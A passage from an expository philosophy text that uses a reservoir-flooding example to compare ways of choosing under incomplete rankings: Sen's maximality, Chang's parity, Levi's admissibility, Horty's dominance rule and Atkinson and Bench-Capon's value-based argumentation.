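Hesitating was the worst option for the ass, but an operator who hesitates keeps the gates shut, which is Hold, a maximal option. However, an operator who hesitates for some hours and then splits the water has carried out Late split, which is not maximal.

Sen calls the ass's ranking tentatively incomplete, since more information would complete it. He thinks other rankings stay incomplete however long people reason. In his example, terrorists plan to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, with nobody inside, and to kill a thousand people elsewhere, and a man called Ashraf can prevent only one of these attacks. Sen thinks Ashraf could reason as far as possible and conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. He could then reasonably choose either, regardless of what he would still owe the people he failed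 to protect. Many people will think that a thousand lives obviously come first, but they can still accept that other pairs of options have no ranking.

Different units do not cause the gap. Sen points out that someone who loves bananas and hates apples has no trouble choosing between them, although no common unit measures both. The operator likewise needs no common unit to prefer Split to Late split.

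If "better than" has no cycles, a finite set of options always contains at least one maximal option, meaning one that no other option is better than. A search for one can start at any option and move to a better one as long as one exists. Without cycles, the search can never return to an option it has left, so it must stop at a maximal option after a finite number of moves.

Both conditions matter. Earlier, an operator who ignored small differences in safety preferred B to A, C to B and A to C, so every plan had a better one. An infinite set can also lack a maximal option, even without a cycle. Suppose that opening the gates wider always reduces both harms, but opening them all the way breaks them. Every setting short of fully open is then worse than a slightly wider one, so none is maximal.

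Choosing a maximal option differs from satisficing, although both allow an agent to stop without finding the best option. A satisficer compares each option with a standard, while an agent looking for a maximal option compares the options with each other. If the standard is a limit of 7 on each harm, Late split is good enough but not maximal. If the limit is 5, no option is good enough, but three are maximal.

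### The small-improvement argument

An operator who can't choose between Release and Hold might conclude that they are equally bad. There is a simple way to test this. Suppose a crew could build a low bank that saves a few of the fields, so that Improved Release scores (1, 8) instead of (1, 9). Suppose also that the operator, told about the bank, still can't say that opening the gates is better than keeping them shut. The argument then runs as follows:

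1. Neither Release nor Hold is better than the other.
2. Improved Release is better than Release.
3. Improved Release is not better than Hold.
4. Therefore Release and Hold are not equally bad.

If Release and Hold were equally bad, anything better than Release would also be better than Hold, and premises 2 and 3 could not both be true. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, traces this argument to Ronald de Sousa and notes that Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later used it. Her example compares a career in law with one in philosophy. If neither is better, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary doesn't seem to make the law career better than the philosophy career.

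Premise 2 holds here because Improved Release dominates Release, but premise 3 is open to question. An operator who uses a weighted sum with exactly 8/15 on safety accepts premise 1 but must reject premise 3, because Release and Hold tie and any improvement breaks the tie. An operator who treats every weight from 0.45 to 0.6 as acceptable can hold all three premises. Lower scores are better, so Release beats Hold at 0.6, with 4.2 against 5.2, while Hold beats even Improved Release at 0.45, with 4.15 against 4.85.

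### Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability or parity

Philosophers who find the premises plausible disagree about what explains them.

| Explanation | What it implies about Release and Hold |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equally bad, but the operator doesn't know which |
| Vagueness | "Better than" has borderline cases, like "bald", and this pair is one of them |
| Incomparability | Neither is better, they are not equally bad, and no other comparison holds |
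| Parity | Neither is better and they are not equally bad, but they are still comparable |

Someone who favours the ignorance explanation denies that the operator is entitled to premise 1, because "I can't tell which is better" is a much weaker claim than "neither is better". Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. You seem to know everything relevant, and you are the authority on what tastes better to you. Jeff McMahan suggested to her that you might forget how the coffee tasted before you had savoured the tea, so she offers a choice between two dresses, both in view.

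The sceptic can concede the point about drinks and dresses but reject it in all other cases. Chang therefore describes a hiring committee that has to decide which of two philosophers has shown more talent. Its members study all the written work, debate it at length, collect opinions from around the world, and conclude that neither has shown more. She thinks they have positive evidence for this conclusion, and that the sceptic must explain why careful people would so often be wrong in this way. This reply is fairly strong for the committee but weaker for the operator, who has had only one afternoon to think and has no special authority on how bad a ruined harvest is for someone else.

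Chang also has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. She starts with a legal career so badly paid that it is worse than some philosophical career, and adds a dollar at a time until the legal career is better. If a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one, there must be a salary in between at which the legal career is neither. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary. If they were, fifty cents less would make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would turn a worse career into a better one.

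Chang's argument looks like the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap, which suggests that hard comparisons involve vagueness. John Broome defends the view that they are borderline cases of "better than", so it is neither true nor false that Release is better than Hold. Chang denies that her argument has the form of the heap puzzle, because it allows that enough dollars would make the legal career better. She admits that her argument's appeal might still depend on vagueness, but she argues separately that hard cases of this kind are not borderline.

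If neither ignorance nor vagueness explains the case, most philosophers would conclude that the options are incomparable. Chang proposes that they may instead be on a par, a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they aren't equally creative. Then imagine a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is more creative. Chang adds the principle that a small change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. If we go back up the series one step at a time, Mozart must therefore be comparable with every sculptor, including Michelangelo.

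The principle is intuitive, but the argument depends almost entirely on it. *Parity and Comparability* objects that it begs the question against people who believe in incomparability. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the series relies on the vagueness of "comparable". If there is no sharp point at which comparability begins, a principle that seems true of each small step can still lead to a false conclusion. According to Elson, Chang's defence addresses only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument. Chang does suggest that "comparable" isn't vague, since things don't seem to be more or less comparable, but she isn't sure that this is decisive.

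Chang also restricts the principle to cases where an agent can balance gains in one respect against losses in another. Dominance involves no such balancing, and under it a small change can easily rank two plans that were unranked. Plans with harm scores of (6, 7) and (7, 6) are unranked, but taking one point of safety harm off the second gives (6, 6), which dominates the first. An operator who refuses to trade safety against livelihoods at all therefore can't use Chang's argument to show that Release and Hold are on a par. An operator who accepts trade-offs but can't name a precise rate has a better claim to parity.

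This matters to Chang because she thinks that people can justify a choice only between comparable options. Parity would allow many hard choices to be justified, although she leaves for other work how to justify choosing one of two options that are on a par. Sen requires less, since he counts a maximal option as a reasonable choice because nothing better is available, whatever explains the gap in the ranking. This suits an operator who has to act while the explanation is still disputed. The explanation still affects later criticism, because a critic might show that Hold was the worse option if the operator was merely ignorant, but there is no such mistake to find if the options were incomparable or on a par.

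### Levi's test

Even if the operator can't settle on a single weight, some weights may be clearly unacceptable. The philosopher Isaac Levi's book *Hard Choices* (1986) describes moral principles and other commitments as limits on how a person may evaluate options, and these limits rarely leave only one acceptable evaluation. If Jones owes Smith money, his obligation requires him to rank paying in cash and paying by cheque above not paying. It leaves open how he ranks cash against cheque, so he doesn't have to treat them as equally good.

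Levi holds that a rational choice need only be "admissible". In the reservoir case, his rule allows an option only if it has the lowest total on at least one acceptable weight. Maximality is less demanding because it excludes an option only if the same rival beats it on every acceptable weight.

| Weight on safety | Release | Hold | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 5.4 | 4.15 | 6 |
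| 0.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |

If the operator accepts every weight from 0 to 1, Split is maximal. Release does worse than Split at low weights and Hold does worse at high ones, so neither beats it at every weight. But Split fails Levi's test, since no weight gives it the lowest total. If the operator accepts only weights from 0.45 to 0.6, Split isn't maximal, since Release and Hold each beat it at every weight in that range. Release and Hold both pass Levi's test with either range.

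Levi (2006) explains in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* why he wants to exclude options like Split. In his example, George wants to stay the course in the Iraq War, Tony wants to cut and run, and both rank a phased withdrawal in the middle. They agree on how good each possible outcome would be but disagree about the probabilities. Each man's favourite option scores 1 on his scale, and his least favourite scores 0. If phased withdrawal scores below 0.5 for both, it also scores below 0.5 on any weighted average of their views, while one of the other options scores at least 0.5. Phased withdrawal is then "second worst", and Levi thinks they should not choose it. If it scores 0.5 or more for both, it can rank first when their views count equally, and Levi permits it.

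A compromise can never come first if, and only if, its two scores add up to less than 1. Levi instead draws the line at a score below 0.5 on both scales, which misses some failures, such as a compromise that scores 0.3 for one man and 0.6 for the other. Split fails by either test. It scores 2/7 on safety alone, where Release scores 1 and Hold scores 0, and 3/8 on livelihoods alone, where Hold scores 1 and Release scores 0.

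Levi rejects maximality, which he associates with Sen and the statistician Peter Walley, because it permits the compromise even when it is second worst. The coin toss between Release and Hold supports his view well, because its expected total is lower than Split's at every weight. If the mayor and the farmers' representative trust the scores and accept expected totals as a guide, both would rather toss the coin than choose Split, however much they disagree about the weights, so Split is a poor compromise between them.

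Under Levi's test, an operator who accepts every weight may choose Split when the only alternative is Hold, because high weights on safety favour Split, or when the only alternative is Release, because low weights favour Split. When all three plans are available, the test forbids Split. Levi accepts this and concludes that what is permitted depends very strongly on the list of options. His rule therefore can't work by comparing options two at a time. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* makes the related point that the rule produces several rankings, which may disagree, rather than a single order of preference.

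A seemingly easier approach is to treat the acceptable weights as guesses at the right one. If 0.4 and 0.8 are equally likely to be right, the expected totals equal those at 0.6, and Release has the highest total. Levi argues that attaching a probability to each view produces a single new view, which abandons the suspension of judgement this approach was supposed to represent. He also denies that judgements of value or probability are true or false, so he thinks there is no right weight to guess at. Someone who accepts the ignorance explanation believes there is a right weight, so this second objection gives them no reason to reject the average.

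Levi's full rule also covers disagreements about facts. If the mayor and the farmers used different forecasts and different weights, Levi would combine each forecast with each weight and take all four evaluations seriously.

### Horty's rule for uncertain outcomes

The philosopher John Horty proposed a rule for agents who have no probabilities to work with. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019), which belongs to a family of logics about what agents bring about, restates it. The possible states are all the combinations of choices that other agents might make. One act weakly dominates another if its outcomes are at least as good in every state. It strongly dominates the other if it also isn't weakly dominated in return. On Horty's rule, an act is right if no available alternative strongly dominates it.

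Suppose that the harm depends on whether the operator of a second dam downstream opens its gates, and that one number now measures the total harm in each case.

| Option | Second dam opens | Second dam stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 3 | 7 |
| Hold | 6 | 5 |
| Split | 5 | 6 |
| Late split | 5 | 7 |

Split strongly dominates Late split because it does equally well if the second dam opens and better if the dam stays shut. Nothing strongly dominates Release, Hold or Split, so all three are right. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) notes that at least one act always passes this test when the agent has finitely many choices. Papers on this logic call the acts that pass "optimal", but in Sen's terms they are only maximal.

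Horty's rule also defines what an agent ought to do. With finitely many choices, the agent ought to ensure whatever every right act would ensure. The operator therefore ought to avoid the pointless delay, since the right acts, Release, Hold and Split, all avoid it. It doesn't follow that the operator ought to open the gates, because Hold is also right and doesn't open them.

Horty's rule permits options that Levi would reject. If the second dam opens with probability p, the expected harm is 7 − 4p for Release, 5 + p for Hold and 6 − p for Split. Hold has lower expected harm than Split when p is below 1/2, and Release has lower expected harm than Split when p is above 1/3, so Split is never the best choice. Horty's rule still counts it as right. An operator with no idea what the people at the other dam will do may welcome this freedom, but the rule is too permissive for one with even a rough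 forecast.

### Two permitted swaps that make things worse

All these rules judge one choice at a time, and a series of permitted choices can have a bad result. Suppose the current plan is Improved Release, at (1, 8). In the afternoon the operator replaces it with Hold, at (8, 1), which is permitted because neither plan is better. The crew that was going to build the bank goes home. In the evening the operator replaces Hold with Release, at (1, 9), which is permitted for the same reason. The farmers now suffer one more point of harm than under the original plan, and nobody has gained anything.

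This can't happen to an operator with a complete and transitive ranking who only moves to plans at least as good as the current one, because the last plan must then be at least as good as the first. Levi's test doesn't prevent this outcome. If the weights range from 0.45 to 0.6, Hold beats Improved Release at 0.45 and Release beats Hold at 0.6, so both swaps pass. The usual defence is that the operator was never required to make either swap. That is true, but both swaps were permitted, and a set of rules for flood control should give some grounds for criticising the result.

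Planning ahead solves part of the problem. An operator who knows in the afternoon what the evening's options will be can compare the final results and avoid any sequence that ends in Release, because Improved Release is available and dominates it. This doesn't help if the evening's choice comes as a surprise.

Another reply is that agents may not choose an option worse than one they have already given up. The operator has given up Improved Release, so in the evening they may choose Hold but not Release, which is worse than Improved Release. This rule prevents the two swaps from ending in a loss without requiring the operator to rank safety against livelihoods.

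The objection is that the constraint makes the right choice depend on facts that no longer affect anyone. For example, two operators in identical valleys can each choose only Hold or Release that evening. One turned down Improved Release that afternoon, and the other never had that option. The residents and farmers face the same harms in both valleys, yet under the constraint only the second operator may open the gates. A change of shift raises a similar problem. If the constraint binds only the person who refused, a new operator can complete the bad sequence without violating it. If it binds whoever holds the job, each operator needs a record of every plan that earlier operators rejected.

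A defender of the constraint can answer that history often matters to choice. Sen argues that preferences may reasonably depend on the process of choosing, including who makes the choice. But the constraint still needs an exception. If the forecast worsens overnight and Hold now scores (10, 9), Release at (1, 9) dominates it. The constraint would still forbid Release, because it is worse than the plan refused the day before, and the town would be left to flood. The constraint therefore makes sense only for choosing among options that are still maximal.

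The operator could avoid keeping such records by picking one acceptable weight before the flood and using it throughout. With 0.55 on safety, Improved Release totals 4.15, Release 4.6 and Hold 4.85, so the operator would have stayed with the first plan. But the farmers would then lose their fields because of a weight that the operator admits could just as well have been 0.48, which would give Hold the lowest total.

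## Arguing from the values an action promotes and demotes

Farmers who lose their fields because of a weight the operator happened to pick may reasonably want a better explanation. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, have developed a method called value-based argumentation that gives reasons instead of totals. It produces arguments for and against each action from the values the action promotes or demotes, then works out which arguments people should accept given how they rank the values.

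People who share a ranking form an "audience". The term comes from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who thought that whether an argument is acceptable depends partly on the people it addresses. *Value-based Argumentation*, a survey of the field by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, explains why audiences can disagree without anyone making a mistake. People with enough information should be able to settle disputes about facts, since there is only one actual world, but many futures are possible and reasonable people can want different ones. A resident and a farmer could therefore agree on every score in the reservoir table and still accept different arguments.

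### From a model to an argument

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2008), in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, begin with a model of the situation. Each state in the model is a list of facts, such as whether a person is alive. People move from one state to another by joint actions, which contain one action for each person, whether or not they are cooperating. The modeller compares the state after each move with the state just before it, and marks the move with + for every value it promotes, − for every value it demotes and = for every value it leaves unchanged.

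An argument for an action then has five steps:

1. The circumstances are R.
2. Doing A in R would lead to new circumstances S.
3. S has a feature G, which is the goal.
4. Reaching G would promote the value V.
5. So there is a reason to do A, unless somebody can show otherwise.

A goal is different from the value that makes it worth reaching. *States, goals and values* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2016) gives the example of someone who walks into a bar on a hot day and might want a pint of lager, to slake their thirst, or to be happier. Slaking their thirst is the goal, the lager is one way to reach it, and happiness is the value. Someone who thinks water would do just as well is questioning the lager but accepting the goal and the value.

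Sometimes the value lies in the action itself. If Tom enjoys fishing and Dick doesn't, they will have fish for supper whichever of them goes, but the trip promotes pleasure only if Tom goes. *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2018) uses this example to explain why the values promoted or demoted can depend on the joint action as well as on the states before and after it.

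### Reasons for and reasons against

A second kind of argument recommends an action because it avoids circumstances that would demote a value. In the 2008 paper, once Atkinson and Bench-Capon have produced an argument of this kind, they treat it just like the first kind. *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) includes a later list, taken from other work by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, that separates reasons for an action from reasons against it. A reason for an action can be that it achieves something good, keeps it, or makes it possible on the next move. A reason against an action can be that it destroys something good, puts it at risk on the next move, or merely fails to bring it about.

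Their example comes from Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, who can each work or play in summer. Playing promotes pleasure at once but risks starvation in winter. Working demotes pleasure at once but makes a winter feast possible. Each choice therefore has one reason for it and one against it. Anyone who ranks life above pleasure should work, unless they are confident that somebody else will feed them.

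The distinction matters when every option does harm. A reason against Hold isn't automatically a reason for Release, because Release may be just as bad. The second kind of argument turns a reason against Hold into a reason for Release, but only if Release avoids the harm that Hold does. If every option demotes safety, nobody can recommend any of them as a way to avoid demoting it.

### Objections and who has to accept them

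Atkinson and Bench-Capon list 17 critical questions that an opponent can ask about an argument. Eight test the model, for example by asking whether the action is possible and whether it would have the stated consequences. Two ask whether the circumstances are as described and whether the other people will do their part. The remaining seven are about the choice itself.

Three of those seven questions concern whether some other action would lead to the same circumstances, reach the same goal or promote the same value. The other four concern whether the action would also demote the value it is supposed to promote, demote some other value, promote some other value, or rule out another action that would promote some other value. If the operator argues for Release because it protects the town, an opponent could reply that the disused quarry would protect the town too, or that Release ruins the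 farmers.

Each objection counts as an attack on the original argument. An attack succeeds for an audience unless the audience ranks the value behind the attacked argument above the value behind the attack, so it also succeeds when the two values rank equally. The survey gives the example of Sarah, who can't afford both a holiday and a new car. If she prefers the holiday, she can ignore the argument for buying the car. Jeremy, who loves cars, finds the same argument decisive and gives up the holiday.

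Factual objections are an exception. Atkinson and Bench-Capon attach them to the value of truth, which every audience must rank highest. An audience therefore can't dismiss the objection that a gate is jammed because it cares more about the town.

After removing the failed attacks, the audience looks for a set of arguments that meets two conditions. No member may defeat another, and if an outside argument defeats a member, some member must defeat that argument. The audience accepts the largest such set, one to which it can add nothing more. The survey proves that there is exactly one such set if every loop of attacks involves more than one value. In such a loop, an argument that appeals to the lowest-ranked value must attack one that appeals to a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the loop. The proof assumes that the audience ranks no two values in the loop equally.

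Working out what a given audience accepts is quick, but finding out whether *any* audience would accept a given argument can be very slow, because the number of possible rankings grows quickly with the number of values. An official who wants to work backwards from a favourite plan to a ranking that supports it may have a long search when there are many values. With only safety and livelihoods, there are two rankings to try, not counting ties.

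### Hal and Carla

The main example in the 2008 paper is a fuller version of the insulin case. Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and he will die unless he breaks into Carla's house and takes hers. Carla will need it later and will die if nobody replaces it. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman argued that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate her. George Christie replied that Hal would be justified even if he couldn't pay, since nobody should die because of poverty. Christie concluded that Hal can't have an obligation to pay even when he is able to.

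The model records whether each person has insulin, has money and is alive. It includes two values for each person, life and freedom. Dying demotes a person's life, and running out of money demotes their freedom. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that everyone ranks a person's life above that person's freedom, though Hal might still rank his own freedom above Carla's life.

The argument for Hal taking Carla's insulin is that it saves his life. If Carla has no money, the main objection is that she will die. If she has money, the objection is that she may have to spend it on more insulin. Whether Hal should take the insulin depends on who can pay and on how the audience ranks the values.

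| Who has money | Hal should take the insulin if the audience ranks | Hal should pay Carla if the audience ranks | Verdict if both people count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Hal's life above Carla's life | He can't pay | Don't take it |
| Only Carla | Hal's life above Carla's freedom | He can't pay | Take it |
| Only Hal | Hal's life above Carla's freedom | Carla's life above Hal's freedom | Take it and pay |
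| Both | Hal's life above Carla's freedom | Carla's freedom above Hal's freedom | Take it, and either pay or don't |

These results contradict both Coleman and Christie. Hal has to pay when Carla would otherwise die, which Christie denied. But if Carla can afford more insulin herself, someone who counts the two of them equally can accept either Hal paying or not paying, because her life is safe either way and payment only determines who ends up without money.

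The first row is less convincing. If neither Hal nor Carla has money, one of them will die whatever Hal does. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat the two deaths as equally bad when they discuss what the law should be. Yet under their method, Hal should not take the insulin, because Carla's argument attacks Hal's in their diagram but Hal's doesn't attack hers. Her argument therefore wins even when the two lives are valued equally. If each argument attacked the other, an audience that valued both lives equally could accept either. Perhaps someone who breaks into a house ought to need the stronger argument, but the model includes no value, such as property, that would explain why.

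Hal also doesn't know whether Carla has money. If he has money, he should take the insulin and pay, since that is acceptable in either case. If he has none, taking it is right if she can buy more and wrong if she can't. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking it "morally excusable" in this situation, though not morally correct. They think it would be far too demanding to expect Hal to die when saving him might cost Carla only some money.

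They also use rankings to distinguish kinds of people. A self-interested Hal puts his own life above Carla's but still puts her life above his freedom, so he pays when her life depends on it. A selfish Hal puts his own freedom above her life and keeps the money. A sacrificial Hal puts even Carla's freedom above his own life, so he lets himself die, which achieves very little if she could have bought more insulin.

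None of the laws considered works equally well in every case. The most attractive one allows Hal to take the insulin and requires him to pay if he can. In all four cases, it leads to one of the best outcomes available. But when both Hal and Carla have money, it always makes Hal bear the cost, which favours Carla. Letting Hal decide whether to pay avoids this favouritism, but then Carla's life depends on his not being selfish.

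### When to break a rule, and how

The method can also help an agent decide when a rule no longer serves its purpose. A common way to make machines follow rules is to remove the forbidden actions from their options. Bench-Capon and Modgil compare this to putting bollards at a park entrance. The bollards keep vehicles out to protect the people inside, but they also keep out the ambulance when one of them has a heart attack. An agent that knows which value a rule protects can notice when following the rule would demote that value.

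Their main example is the British rule that drivers should keep to the left, which promotes both progress and safety. A driver comes up behind a stationary obstacle while another vehicle approaches in the opposite lane, and both vehicles could still stop safely. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, so there are 25 joint actions.

| Driver's action | What happens |
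|---|---|
| Continue or slow down | The driver hits the obstacle, which demotes their own progress and safety |
| Stop | The driver loses progress but stays safe |
| Change lane | If the other vehicle continues or slows down, both drivers lose progress and safety in a head-on crash. If it stops, only the other driver loses progress |
| Mount the pavement | Pedestrians may be hurt |

Most people would stop, which obeys the rule. Only someone who cares enough about progress to risk a crash would change lane and hope that the other driver stops. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that the driver could support this hope with further arguments about the other driver, or calculate an expected value. But even if the other driver is certain to stop, changing lane only passes the delay on to them, so a driver who gives both people's progress equal importance gains nothing by changing lane.

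If no vehicle is coming, the driver should break the rule, because changing lane then harms nobody, while stopping still prevents progress. Changing lane is also the best way to break the rule, because mounting the pavement might hurt a pedestrian, even if one is unlikely to be there. This answers both questions well, but the case is easy because one option does no harm.

The marks don't record how bad a collision is. In the harder version, continuing and slowing down get the same marks because both end in a collision, even though hitting a parked lorry at walking pace is much better than hitting it at full speed.

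### Plus and minus signs for the reservoir

In the reservoir case, every option demotes both safety and livelihoods, so all four rows of the table get − for each value. The marks therefore give no reason to prefer one plan to another. They don't even show that Split is better than Late split.

Suppose the operator counts any harm score below 2 as neutral.

| Option | Safety | Livelihoods |
|---|---|---|
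| Release | = | − |
| Hold | − | = |
| Split | − | − |
| Late split | − | − |

One argument supports Release because Release avoids demoting safety, and another supports Hold because Hold avoids demoting livelihoods. The two arguments attack each other. For an audience that puts safety first, the attack on Release fails and the attack on Hold succeeds, so it accepts Release. An audience that puts livelihoods first accepts Hold. Split avoids neither harm, so neither audience has an argument for it.

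The explanation for the farmers is that the operator opened the gates to keep the town safe, and safety comes before livelihoods. The farmers can challenge that ranking, or ask whether the quarry would have protected the town just as well. But the explanation would be the same if Release did 2 points of harm to livelihoods instead of 9. And if its harm to safety rose from 1 to 2, Release would get a second minus sign and lose its only argument, even though it would still be by far the safest plan.

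Changing the baseline doesn't solve the problem. Compared with Hold, the other three plans all promote safety and demote livelihoods. An audience that puts safety first then has the same reason to choose Release, which reduces harm to safety by seven points, as to choose Late split, which reduces it by one.

*States, goals and values* offers another way to compare options, based on evidence that people care more about avoiding losses than about making gains. An agent could avoid losses first and use its ranking of values only to choose among the remaining options. This doesn't help if losses are measured from the state before the flood, because every plan brings losses on both values. If they are measured from Hold, the method always favours Hold, because every other plan must make the farmers worse off to make the town safer.

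Bench-Capon and Modgil compare values only in pairs, and if a move affects several values, they use only the one the audience ranks highest. They also don't consider how far an action promotes a value, though they think it might be desirable to do so. They leave both limitations for later because researchers haven't agreed on the best approach and because they don't think the general principle depends on it.

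Using only the highest-ranked value can leave a worse plan acceptable. Suppose the operator counts any harm of 6 or less as neutral. Split then demotes nothing, while Release still demotes livelihoods, so every audience should prefer Split. But an audience that puts safety first finds the two plans equally good, since both protect the town. The objection that Release ruins the farmers fails because it rests on a lower-ranked value, so Release remains acceptable. Even a lexical ranking would avoid this mistake by using livelihoods to break the tie.

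Atkinson and Bench-Capon avoided the mistake in the insulin case only by comparing more than the highest-ranked value. When both people have money, Carla survives whether Hal pays her or she buys more insulin herself, so they set her life aside and ask whose freedom matters more. If they had compared only the highest-ranked value, a self-interested Hal could not have decided, because that value is Carla's life on both sides.

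Amounts also matter in the insulin case. Researchers who simulated it had to use three levels of money: too little to buy insulin, enough, and more than enough. Without the third level, paying Carla when she already had enough would have made no difference to her.

Bench-Capon and Modgil are right that none of this affects their general principle that machines should be able to reason about the values behind rules. But it matters far more when every option harms something, because the options then often get the same marks and differ only in degree.

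The audience's ranking also needs a justification. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest looking at court decisions, which often favour one value over another, and at stories that a society uses to teach morality. These sources can conflict. In the fable, the ant lets the idle grasshopper starve, while in the parable of the prodigal son, the father feeds the son who wasted his inheritance. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that several rankings may fit the evidence, and think some variety among agents may be good. That wouldn't help an operator who has to choose between a ranking that favours opening the gates and one that favours keeping them shut.

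### Having enough of a value

A more promising way to account for degrees is to ask how much of a value people need. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, draws on Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which puts food, shelter and sleep at the bottom and personal fulfilment at the top. Bench-Capon thinks the needs at the bottom can be satisfied. Someone who has had enough to eat gets no benefit from more food, and eating far too much is a vice. Some of the higher needs seem different, because meeting them more fully is generally better.

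Bench-Capon and Modgil trace this distinction to Herbert Simon's 1978 paper *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*. They note that Simon used it to describe how different people treat a single value, utility. Bench-Capon applies it to the values themselves, so the same person can want enough money but as much leisure as possible.

*States, goals and values* turns this into rules for deciding when an action promotes or demotes a value. If a person only needs enough of a value, an action promotes it only when the person has too little, and demotes it only when the action takes them below the threshold. If more is always better, every increase promotes the value and every decrease demotes it.

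This can reverse the usual effect of wages. Suppose a worker needs £75 a day and earns £80 by working eight hours at £10 an hour. A pay rise gives them no reason to work longer. But if the rate falls to £9, eight hours bring in only £72, and a ninth brings the total to £81. The worker now has a reason to accept overtime, as long as a nine-hour day leaves enough leisure. How the worker ranks money against leisure makes no difference here, because one choice provides enough of both.

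Thresholds based on need, such as the largest loss from which a farm can recover, can also justify the reservoir's neutral range. If the threshold for each value is 6, Split demotes nothing. This is the earlier method of setting a limit for each value, except that the limits now determine which arguments are available.

But more safety may well always be better. If so, every plan demotes safety, since every plan does at least one point of harm. With the same threshold of 6 for livelihoods, the only arguments left are that Hold and Split preserve the farms. For an audience that puts safety first, the objection that these plans demote safety defeats both arguments. Release has no argument in its favour. This audience therefore rejects every plan, including the one that best protects the town. Measuring how much each plan promotes or demotes a value is thus most necessary when people care about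 that value without limit.

The threshold rules also help little when an agent can't reach any of the thresholds. In the overtime example, Atkinson and Bench-Capon find that agents who can't get enough of either money or leisure act as though more of each were always better, and choose by how they rank the two values. In the reservoir case, this again gives all four plans the same marks.

Bench-Capon also uses the hierarchy to justify the ranking, arguing that people should meet more basic needs first. This explains why life comes before pleasure in the fable, but it is less helpful in a flood. Maslow's lowest level includes both food and shelter, while protection from the elements belongs to the level above. Ruined harvests and flooded houses could each count as a threat to the most basic needs, so the order would depend largely on how the operator described the harms.

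### Comparing arguments with expected utility

Expected utility is the obvious alternative for an agent who isn't sure what will happen. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Applied to Hal, it gives a clearer answer than the arguments did. Suppose that each life counts equally, that losing a life costs 1, and that running out of money costs f, which is less than 1. Hal has no money and thinks there is a probability p that Carla has some. The expected costs are:

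Refusing: 1

Taking the insulin: (1 − p) + pf

The second figure is lower whenever p is above zero, so Hal should take the insulin if there is any chance that Carla can replace it. Horty's rule gives the same answer without probabilities, because taking the insulin is just as good as refusing if Carla has no money and better if she has some. On either approach, Hal is right to take it and needs no excuse. The 2008 paper reaches a different conclusion only because it settles the tie in favor of Carla's argument when neither of them has money.

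Atkinson and Bench-Capon combine the two approaches in their 2018 paper, starting from the difficulty of predicting other people. One of their test cases is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player offers to share a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A purely self-interested player would accept any offer above zero, but people very often reject the smallest ones. The first player therefore can't assume that the second only wants money.

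In the earlier method, an agent had to show that everyone else would choose the actions its argument relied on. To do this, it had to make assumptions about their beliefs and values, and about what they assumed about each other. *States, goals and values* gives an example with two trains approaching a tunnel that is safe for only one at a time. If both agents put safety before progress, both trains could wait forever. They can avoid this if the first agent counts entering the tunnel as progress only when it knows the tunnel is safe, and the second agent knows this and goes first. This works only because the second agent knows exactly how the first one reasons.

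In the 2018 method, the agent making the choice instead considers everything the others might do, and uses only its own beliefs and preferences. The method draws on expected utility to compare the options, then presents the reasoning as arguments and objections. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that the model reproduces the results of experiments with the Ultimatum Game in real societies. This is evidence that the model can describe how people choose, but it doesn't show that they choose well.

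They keep the arguments mainly so that other people can examine them. They complain that theories based on utility often take the utility function as given, which leaves nothing to debate, and they point out that a court's verdict is of no practical use without reasons. Bench-Capon's 2019 paper makes a related point about excuses. A chess program that plays for a team might settle for a draw when the team needs a win. If the program only maximises its expected result in its own game, that is the reason it can give for the draw. A program that compares arguments can record that it put its own result before the team's, which its critics can recognise as selfish.

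This contrast is somewhat unfair to expected utility. Anyone can write down a weight and let other people challenge it, as the analysts of the nuclear waste sites did, and a ranking of values can be as arbitrary as a weight. The real advantage of arguments is that people can raise a consideration the original list left out, such as the needs of the team or the disused quarry, without first saying how much it is worth.

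The operator can use both. In the earlier example with a second dam downstream, Release has lower expected harm than Hold whenever the chance that the second dam opens is above 2/5. The operator can tell the farmers that the gates should open because the second dam will probably open too. Farmers who accept the harm figures then know that they would have to show the chance is less than 2/5 to defeat that argument.

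## Justifying an action as the only harmless one

An operator who doesn't want to defend a weight, a ranking or a forecast might try a shorter explanation, which is that every other plan would have hurt somebody. That can't justify any of the four plans in the table, since each of them does some harm itself. But suppose the valley also has a diversion channel that can carry the whole flood to an empty marsh, so that using it scores 0 on both safety and livelihoods. The operator can then argue by elimination:

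1. The only options are Channel, Release, Hold, Split and Late split.
2. Every option except Channel demotes a value.
3. An agent should not demote a value when it can avoid doing so.
4. Therefore the operator should choose Channel.

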